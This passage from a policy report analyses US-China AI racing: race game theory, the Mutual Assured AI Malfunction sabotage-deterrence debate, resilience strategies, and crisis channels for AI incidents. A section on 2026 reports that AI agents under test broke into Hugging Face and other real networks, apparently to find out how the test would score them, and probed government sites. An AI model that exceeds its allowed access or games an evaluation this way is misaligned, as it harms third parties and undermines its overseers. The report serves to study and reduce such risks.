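4. A system that could defeat the world's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and racing makes loss of control more likely.
5. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.
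6. States should therefore prefer joint restraint to racing, and should race only if they expect their rivals to.

A state might avoid an attack if its rival hasn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then it has no one to race against. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but a project this large would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is close and neither side can spare time for safety.

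This last possibility is a problem for a popular argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to "get safety right". A country with a two-year lead could spend six months on testing and still be ahead. But a lead long enough to allow such caution could also frighten the country that is behind. Rendall and colleagues add that the argument depends on Washington choosing to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the current administration would.

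The likelihood of an attack is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Espionage might make an attack unnecessary, since a state that can steal its rival's models has less to fear from the project. But such theft would also deprive the leader of the advantage it was racing to gain.

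The weakest step in Katzke and Futerman's argument is probably the conclusion that states face a trust dilemma. Joint restraint can be better than a joint race in a prisoner's dilemma too, but in a trust dilemma it must also be better than racing alone and probably winning. Katzke and Futerman get this result by assuming that states want security, not domination. In the illustrative game, a state that wanted only security might value victory at 60, the same as joint restraint, and then even a small risk of catastrophe would make racing alone the worse choice. A state that values victory at 100 would prefer joint restraint only if it believed the risk was above 40%. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has declared that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance", though it is hard to know how much risk any government would accept for that.

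An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the United States would have to trust China to hold back from building superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will build the system, because 10% is less than 20%. If good enough evidence brought its estimate for China below 10%, it would do better to hold back.

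A state can have good reason to hold back without being certain that its rival will too. In the trust dilemma with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, it should hold back if it is more than about 58% confident in its rival's restraint. If *q* is 0.8, confidence above 17% is enough, because a joint race is much worse. Katzke and Futerman conclude that imperfect verification can be good enough when a race is very dangerous. The result is less encouraging when the danger seems moderate, because with *p* = 0.42 and *q* = 0.5, a state would need about 90% confidence.

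### What RAND's models add

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between a baseline approach to AGI and a faster one with less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either chooses the faster approach, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*, which is less than 0.5.

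A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in which joint caution and joint acceleration are both stable. For instance, if *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so joint caution is stable only if *c* is above 24. Under this formula, a country could also ease the race without relying on fear of catastrophe. If it credibly promised to share the benefits of AGI, it would raise *B* and so weaken its rival's reason to accelerate.

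Countries can also revise their plans as they go. In a second version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let *s* be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* the return to each country when both are cautious, and *F* the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks one approach and sticks to it, joint caution is stable when:

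((1 − *s*) / *s*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

If AGI seems far away, *s* is close to 1 and the left side is close to zero, so ordinary returns matter most. These returns favour restraint if caution earns more in the short run, perhaps because customers want reliable products, and favour racing if speed earns more. With a gain of 24 and *s* = 0.9, a country that could earn just 5 more per round by accelerating alone would do so unless *c* were above 69. Profits from today's products could therefore keep a race going even between governments that both fear the outcome.

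Countries that respond to each other's behaviour can also agree to be cautious, with each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this can work as long as joint caution benefits them more per round than joint acceleration. But the threat only deters a country that expects to be caught. If everyone knew which round would be the last, the threat would fail completely. Nobody could punish cheating in that round, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

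*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic. Root models the United States and China as players whose economies would grow most if they cooperated, but who have an incentive to sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about how much repetition helps, but in both models a serious enough shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile.

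Both RAND papers leave out a good deal. Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries are equally capable and agree about the risks, and that *c* is the same whether one or both accelerate. Under that last assumption, racing is always the best response to a racing rival, which rules out the last two games in the table above.

Roussel and colleagues allow for one state being ahead, and find the temptation to race strongest when the two are nearly level. When the gap is larger, the leader may slow down for fear of catastrophe while the state behind races to take advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a model in which a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. A leader thinking of slowing down should therefore worry most about a rival that is both hostile and close behind.

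### What states know about each other

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that knowing more about each other's progress can make states either safer or less safe. In their model, states trade safety against performance as they compete to deploy a dangerous military technology. If they discover that one is far ahead, they compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the other has little hope of catching up. If they discover that they are close, each has more reason to sacrifice safety for performance.

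Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. A developer has little reason to skip a safety test to save a week if that week would not affect its chance of winning. Exaggerated claims that the first country to reach superintelligence will control the world may therefore make developers less careful, even if no government changes its policy.

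*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms that each want to stop only if their rivals stop, provided the risk of disaster is high relative to profits. If they can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. Evidence that a rival is holding back should therefore make a firm more likely to stop, while detailed evidence that the rival is only a month behind could make it less likely to.

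### The argument that faster development would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in a collection with colleagues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. States then know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what those rivals intend to do with it. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. AI is harder to observe than missiles, so the uncertainty could be worse. A shorter wait for AGI would leave fewer opportunities for a fatal mistake.

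Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate crises and predict, for example, how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics or whether sanctions would lead to escalation. If rivals used similar simulations, they might misread each other less often. She expects governments and companies to run their own systems, with common methods for testing them, rather than share one system under the United Nations.

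Kreps's argument requires development to be visible as well as fast, because rivals would need to see published test results, training compute or similar signs of progress. But Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy, and Kreps accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open and its rival is not. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while many experts now expect it within a decade. If they are right, the ambiguous period is already short, and there is less to gain by shortening it further.

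Miles Brundage, another contributor to the same collection, considers speed itself the problem. He writes that companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Some of the change may reflect better testing methods, but he attributes part of it to competition. He also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allow each company to relax its safeguards if others do. In the illustrative game, such corner-cutting raises *q*, so faster development would make both states safer only if it prevented enough misunderstandings to compensate.

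Kreps does not estimate either effect, and it is hard to see how anyone could yet. Even reaching AGI might not end the uncertainty, since states would still have to guess how quickly their rivals could move from AGI to superintelligence. Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, and governments could act on it alone by publishing test results and compute figures without hurrying. They would still have to accept that openness might reveal a close race, a risk that Emery-Xu and colleagues identify.

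## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage

A state losing an AI race can speed up, accept defeat, or try to slow the leader down. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced MAIM as part of a plan that also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying economically competitive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

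The idea of threatening to attack data centres predates MAIM. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligence could escape human control. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. MAIM can begin without such an agreement, because a sufficiently powerful state can make the threat alone.

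### The argument for MAIM

The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them too. A large lead therefore threatens their survival.
2. Rivals can see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it at a cost they are willing to bear.
4. The state running the project believes they would do so.
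5. No state therefore makes an open bid for dominance.

The first premise doesn't require the leader to have hostile plans. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure Russia. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Faster research can turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap in capability, as the earlier arithmetic on compounding leads showed. A recursion would also leave people with little oversight of what the systems were building, so even the leader's allies would have reason to worry.

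Better technical safety would remove only one of these two dangers. If the leader could show that it would keep control of its superintelligence, rivals would no longer need to fear an accident, but they would have more reason to fear that the leader could use the system against them.

The second and third premises depend mostly on the size of frontier AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja note that these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take time and money that its owner would rather spend on AI research.

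Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions that a state could take if it felt threatened by a rival's AI project. The ladder runs from espionage through covert cyberattacks that interfere with training to physical attacks on data centres. By starting with the lower steps, the state can warn its rival that it has gone too far while there is still time to negotiate.

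### A description of the world and a policy for it

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes how states will behave, because states have both the means and the motive to sabotage threatening projects. Separately, they recommend that governments maintain this situation and make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke sabotage, building data centres away from cities, and not protecting those centres so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

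Either claim could be true without the other. If states will sabotage each other's projects but doing so is likely to cause a war, a sensible government should look for a way out of MAIM. If today's projects turn out to be hard to sabotage, governments that favor MAIM could still agree to make them more vulnerable.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely the first claim is, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%.

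On the same estimates, there is a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Sabotage would lead to a confrontation twice for every three times it led to a settlement. Read strictly, the 25% also leaves out the best outcome for a deterrent, in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to attack. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that sabotage could be quite likely without producing a stable peace.

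The evidence that frontier projects are vulnerable is stronger than the evidence that governments think in the way MAIM requires. Mazarr observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might not feel threatened until very late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies don't need much reason to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare to disrupt them. That seems right, but preparing an attack deters a rival only if the rival knows about the preparations and believes that leaders would order the attack.

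### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two arrangements work quite differently. Under MAD, two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

| Feature | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is aimed at | The attacker's country | The rival's AI project |
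| When a state acts on the threat | After a nuclear attack has begun | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | Usually clear, since sensors can detect missiles | Often unclear, since progress can be gradual or secret |
| Purpose of the threatened action | To punish | To prevent |
| What the arrangement needs | Weapons that can survive an attack | AI projects that cannot |
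| Whether the target must know who acted | Yes, in order to retaliate | Not for the sabotage to work |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear red line, visible attacks, reliable retaliation and a shared understanding of how deterrence works. They find that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to prevent a danger rather than to punish an attack. Sabotage can stop a project even if its owner never learns who was responsible.

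This answers the complaint about attribution, but a threat to prevent is usually weaker than a threat to punish. RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argues that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. The state may therefore decide to continue and risk sabotage.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and holding back is worth nothing. If rivals can stop the project with probability *s*, the state expects 100(1 − *s*) − 10 from racing, so it will race unless *s* is above 90%. If it would also suffer a punishment worth −100 whenever its rivals stopped the project, any *s* above 45% would deter it. Without the punishment, the threshold would fall to 30% if holding back were worth 60, perhaps because the rival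 agreed to slow down too. MAIM therefore looks much more plausible as a way to enforce a bargain than as a threat on its own.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. They describe deterrence as a path towards agreements with verification, and hope MAIM will hold for some years until states can move to something more stable. Delaney also thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects.

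Mazarr's objection is more basic. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first at all times. But AI projects are only partly comparable to missiles. An AI project might make its owner steadily stronger without attacking anyone, which a missile in its silo does not, so a rival may not feel able to ignore the project even if it could safely ignore the missile.

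### Can rivals see a project in time?

A state can't sabotage a project in time if it doesn't know how far the project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that it will know:

- Chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent considerably less than American developers spend on frontier models, senior American officials said they were surprised.
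- A breakthrough might take effect before intelligence agencies can understand it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are harder to watch than one central project.
- Spying may itself provoke a rival, since an agent who can monitor a project can probably steal from it too.

A state that misses a real breakthrough could end up at its rival's mercy, while one that mistakes ordinary activity for a breakthrough could start a needless conflict. Either side may also attack first because it fears the other is about to act on such a false alarm.

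Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's transparency measures would reduce it. (Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both the criticism and the reply.) They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't make rivals easier to observe, but a policy of sabotage makes false alarms more dangerous. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to pull ahead might sabotage the rival's project under such a policy, when it might otherwise just spend more on its own research.

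### Where is the red line?

A nuclear attack is an obvious event, but AI improves in many small steps. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state makes a series of advances that are each too small to justify a response. By the time its rival decides the advances have gone too far, it may be too late to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a red line. They think sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

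It is harder to tell when a rival has crossed a red line on automating AI research than one on cyberattacks. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is a hostile act that its victim will notice, whereas a company may automate research for ordinary commercial reasons, one task at a time, inside its own offices. Even the company's own government might not know when the last human researcher stopped making important decisions. Talks between states could make the red line clearer. A minor act of sabotage could also serve as a warning, but only if the target recognises it as sabotage and understands what provoked it.

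Even a clear line may be set too late. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years. If it turned out to be faster, they would have states use the same transparency measures to enforce an earlier line, with a wider safety margin. But an earlier line would forbid more ordinary research, so states would find it harder to accept.

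### What would sabotage achieve?

Sabotage is unlikely to end a determined state's AI programme. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a data centre's owner can rebuild it or move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state might press on, but expect the threat to be useful even then. It could push the state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the state ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn a good deal about its intentions.

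A delay can be valuable when the race is close. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, as Pimpale estimates, a six-month delay would remove most of its lead. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. The saboteur might have to keep attacking, though, and the first attack would show the leader which weaknesses to fix. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block the attack, so the threat might stop working when it mattered most.

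### Would strikes lead to war?

Wildeford and Delaney think escalation is the biggest problem for the credibility of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In 2018, the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China's leaders took this seriously, they might decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous than trying to stop it. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

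Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the danger of war. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is already behaving aggressively, and sabotage in response is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also stress that a state can start with mild measures. Cyberattacks are already common between rivals, as Delaney observes, and attract much less retaliation than missiles would.

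The mildest measures are probably also the least effective. A covert cyberattack might spoil a few weeks of training without starting a war, but a project with good backups could recover quickly. Destroying several data centres would cause a much longer delay, but any government would find it very hard not to respond. MAIM can work only if some form of sabotage does serious damage at a risk the attacker can accept, and neither side of the debate has shown whether such an option exists.

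Sabotage could also become routine without deterring anyone. In the simplest version of Root's model, which has a single round and no new weapons, the United States and China both choose sabotage. Root's result shows that two rational states might keep sabotaging each other's projects instead of showing the restraint that MAIM's supporters expect the threat to produce.

### Could a project escape?

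A state might protect its project by hiding it, putting it underground, or spreading the training across many sites. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could do this while threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but it would keep an outright American victory possible, and they aren't sure it would be more dangerous than a MAIM regime that lacks clear red lines.

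For now, the best reply is that the most capable projects need enormous amounts of hardware in a few places. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that changing this would take a state a long time, and it would fall behind in the meantime. Rivals would also take unusually heavy protection as a sign that something important was going on. This reply will weaken if developers learn to train strong models with less compute or across scattered sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in that case, but AI Frontiers objects that the tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

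Keeping projects vulnerable also creates a safety risk. Delaney notes that a government that favours MAIM might choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what its laboratories are doing and disrupt them without missiles. But criminals and terrorists could use some of the same weaknesses to steal a dangerous model, a theft that the rest of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy is meant to prevent.

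### The resilience alternative

Frelinger and Mueller also worry that a race to AGI could lead to war. They propose "AGI Rideout", which means making sure that the United States could withstand whatever a rival did, rather than threatening the rival's project. The idea comes from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could ride out an attack had less need to launch on warning.

Under AGI Rideout, the United States would protect the systems and industries that AI depends on, so that an attack on them would achieve less. It would also develop defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival with better AI would gain less from using it. Frelinger and Mueller reject an all-out race as too dangerous, but they don't propose slowing AI down, because they don't want to disrupt American technological progress. They mainly want to avoid a disaster whatever course AI takes and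 to leave future leaders as many options as possible. The United States could start without China's agreement and without knowing who will develop AGI first.

Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare all of society for accidents and attacks involving AI. It would disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, strengthen others, and build in spare capacity. RAND suggested in July 2026 that this kind of preparation could become a competitive advantage, because a country that copes well with AI failures might overtake one that reached advanced AI sooner.

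Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. He expects thousands of small advances that come sooner in some fields than in others and take years to turn into usable power, so he sees no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. If he is right, MAIM would have countries threaten war to prevent a sudden dominance that will never come. But if a recursion turned a small lead into an overwhelming one within a year, resilience might not be enough, because a country can't easily prepare for weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

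MAIM fits best when the AI transition lasts months or a few years. Delaney notes that if progress is too fast, rivals won't notice in time, and if it is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. Resilience is more useful when progress is slow, but would do at least some good at any speed.

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would cause panic. This is a fair criticism of Mazarr's plan to conceal AI infrastructure, which fits poorly with his call for reassurance. A Chinese analyst might see little difference between a data centre hidden to protect it from attack and one hidden because it is being used to seek dominance. Spare capacity and better protection for hospitals or power grids would cause much less alarm.

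### A rival's unexplained data centre

Suppose satellite images show that China is building a data centre far larger than any it has built before. No company has claimed it, and Beijing refuses to explain it. It might be for a national cloud computing service or for a secret attempt at intelligence recursion. AI Frontiers also uses the example of a national cloud service to show how the United States could misread a Chinese stockpile of chips. In the RAND exercise described by Predd and colleagues, participants learned from intelligence reports that China had approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Real officials are unlikely to get such a clear account of a rival's plans.

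A government that followed MAIM would first try to find out more and warn China that it was concerned. If the answers were unsatisfactory, it might turn to covert sabotage. But it could easily be wrong about the site. Suppose two of 100 large data centres house a real bid for dominance, and analysts correctly identify 90% of such bids but also raise a false alarm about 5% of the other sites. On average they will flag 1.8 real bids and 4.9 harmless data centres, so a flagged site has only a 27% chance of housing a real bid.

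Whether a 27% chance that the site is dangerous justifies sabotage depends on how much harm a successful bid for superintelligence and Chinese retaliation would each do. Suppose that a bid would succeed if left alone and do the United States 100 units of harm, that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping it, and that the expected harm from retaliation is 20 units. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance that the site is dangerous is above 40%, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. At 27%, the United States should wait. If it expected 200 units of harm from a successful bid, the threshold would be 20%, and the same evidence would justify sabotage. Officials who are convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the world will therefore act on much weaker evidence than officials who expect less harm.

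Under AGI Rideout, the government would improve its own defences, prepare for attacks on its AI infrastructure, and continue its research, none of which would require it to decide first what the site was for. In the example, if these measures cut the loss from a successful Chinese bid from 100 to 60, sabotage would be worthwhile only if the government were more than 67% sure that the site housed a bid. If China also protected the site well enough to cut sabotage's chance of success to 25%, no amount of certainty would justify an attack, since even with a certain bid the expected benefit would be 15, less than the loss of 20 from the attack itself. The two countries would be less likely to fight over a false alarm, but if the site did house a bid, the United States would have to accept the result.

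China would face the same question far more often, because American firms own most of the world's AI computing capacity and keep building large data centres. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, a Chinese agency watching 200 harmless American sites would wrongly flag about ten of them. A credible explanation of what a site is for would therefore help both countries, whichever strategy they preferred. Refusing to give one would prove little, since a government might have ordinary military or commercial secrets to protect.

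## AI accidents between states, human control of force and crisis communication

Rival states often launch covert cyberattacks on each other to spy or sabotage. In 2026, AI agents being tested also broke into real computer networks, although nobody had ordered an attack. A government that finds an intruder may have to respond before it knows the cause.

### The incidents of 2026

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July while taking a test of their cyber skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,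 reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would score them. Nobody at OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face, but an outside observer would have seen a large, coordinated attack.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest test was in April.

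Two other cases involved governments. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI said it had no evidence that individual records were accessed. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also probed US government sites over the summer. Probing a site is less serious than entering it, but a spy would also probe a site before trying to enter it.

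Much of this information comes from the companies. Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that some incidents became known only because companies reported them (Al-Sayed 2026, in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*). Nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect Washington of an attack, but China would have much more reason to.

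### An American agent in a Chinese ministry

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent's cyber skills, and a fault in the test gives the agent access to the internet. The agent enters a Chinese ministry's network while looking for information that might help it score well. The timeline below is invented, but the laboratory takes nine days to find out, the same time that passed between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery of it.

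| Day | What happens | What Beijing knows | What Washington knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the network | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | It copies files and creates accounts so that it can return | A skilled intruder is using rented servers in a third country | Nothing |
| 4 | The test ends and the agent stops | The intruder has gone quiet, and an American company paid for the servers | Nothing |
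| 6 | Beijing accuses Washington of an attack | Washington denies it | Its own agencies say they were not involved |
| 9 | The laboratory finds the ministry's files in its records | Washington has changed its story | An American AI agent was responsible |

Beijing would have good reasons to suspect an attack. The agent uses the same techniques as a human hacker, and the ministry's security staff can see what it does but not the instructions it received. Spies also rent servers through private companies to hide who they work for. The silence after day 4 does not rule out an attack, because an intruder who has secured a way back in may also stop for a while. Washington truthfully denies an attack on day 6, but a guilty government would also deny it. When Washington then blames a laboratory's test, it appears to be replacing its denial with a better excuse.

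A break-in at a civilian ministry would probably lead to a protest and perhaps retaliation in kind, since states spy on each other constantly. The danger is much greater if the network also carries military communications, or if the two countries are already in crisis over Taiwan. Al-Sayed points out that an agent could reach systems that support both conventional and nuclear forces. If an agent interfered with a nuclear command network, the victim might have only minutes to decide whether its rival was attacking, according to the American and Chinese experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

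Automated defences could shorten the time further. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes how a defensive system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and how the other country might mistake that response for a deliberate attack and retaliate. In the example, China's defences might disable the servers the agent was using. If an American hospital rented space on the same servers, the US government would first hear of the incident as a Chinese cyberattack on a hospital.

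### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel lets one government quickly warn another about a dangerous event. In this example, Washington had nothing to report for nine days, so a secure line would not have been enough.

The two governments would first need a threshold for sending an alert, which could be based on the target. Each government could promise an alert whenever one of its country's AI systems enters a network belonging to the other's government, armed forces or critical infrastructure. The target is easier to identify than the agent's intent, which can take days to work out. A threshold based on damage would not cover the example, since the agent destroyed nothing. If every stray probe triggered an alert, officials might get so many that they stopped reading them carefully.

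The channel also needs staff who can answer at any hour, understand a technical message and reach someone with the authority to act. These staff need contacts in the AI laboratories too. Governments own their nuclear weapons, so they can usually find out what has happened to those weapons. Al-Sayed observes that private companies hold the facts about frontier AI, and that the US regulates them lightly. She considers a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. That may be too strong, since a company that reports voluntarily could still prevent a misunderstanding, but the US government can't pass on a warning that a laboratory hasn't shared with it.

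Agreeing in advance on what an alert will contain saves time and reduces the risk of mistranslation. An alert should identify the network and the time of entry, report whether the agent has stopped, and explain how to remove anything it left behind. BOL News suggests that officials could also say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Being able to say "still under investigation" would let them send an alert before they were sure of the cause. But explaining how the agent got in might require Washington to reveal a weakness that American spies were also using.

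Finally, the recipient needs a reason to believe the message, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Suppose Beijing initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington would always report a real accident, and after a deliberate attack it would falsely claim an accident with probability *m*. Once Beijing receives the message, it should put the chance of an accident at:

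1 / (1 + *m*)

If *m* is 1, Beijing learns nothing from the message, and the chance stays at 50%. If *m* is 0.8, the chance rises only to 56%, but if *m* is 0.1, it rises to 91%. Washington therefore has to send something that an attacker would not want to send. A list of every account the agent created would help, because a spy who gave Beijing that list would lose access to the network. An alert that arrives before the ministry notices anything would also be more convincing than an explanation on day 9. A record of honest alerts about smaller incidents would make later ones easier to believe, though a single lie could ruin that record.

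### The hotline of 1963 and the agreement of 1971

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, in which important messages had taken hours to arrive. It was a text link rather than a telephone, so that both sides had an exact wording to translate. Neither side had to use it for any particular event. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate.

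The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The owner of the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Both sides agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to announce some missile launches in advance. In 1987, the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Al-Sayed describes as a secure, round-the-clock channel for notifications.

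In the example, a link like the 1963 hotline would let Beijing ask Washington its question privately on day 2, but Washington would not know the answer. A duty like the one in the 1971 agreement would require Washington to report the intrusion once it knew about it, even if it could not yet explain the cause. That duty would work much better if laboratories had a similar duty to tell Washington.

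The duty to make a weapon harmless is harder to apply to AI. A laboratory can stop its agent, but it may not know about every account or piece of software the agent has left in other people's networks. A possible nuclear detonation is also a much clearer trigger for an alert than "a serious AI incident", so the United States and China would need to give examples of what they meant by that term.

### The US-China channel

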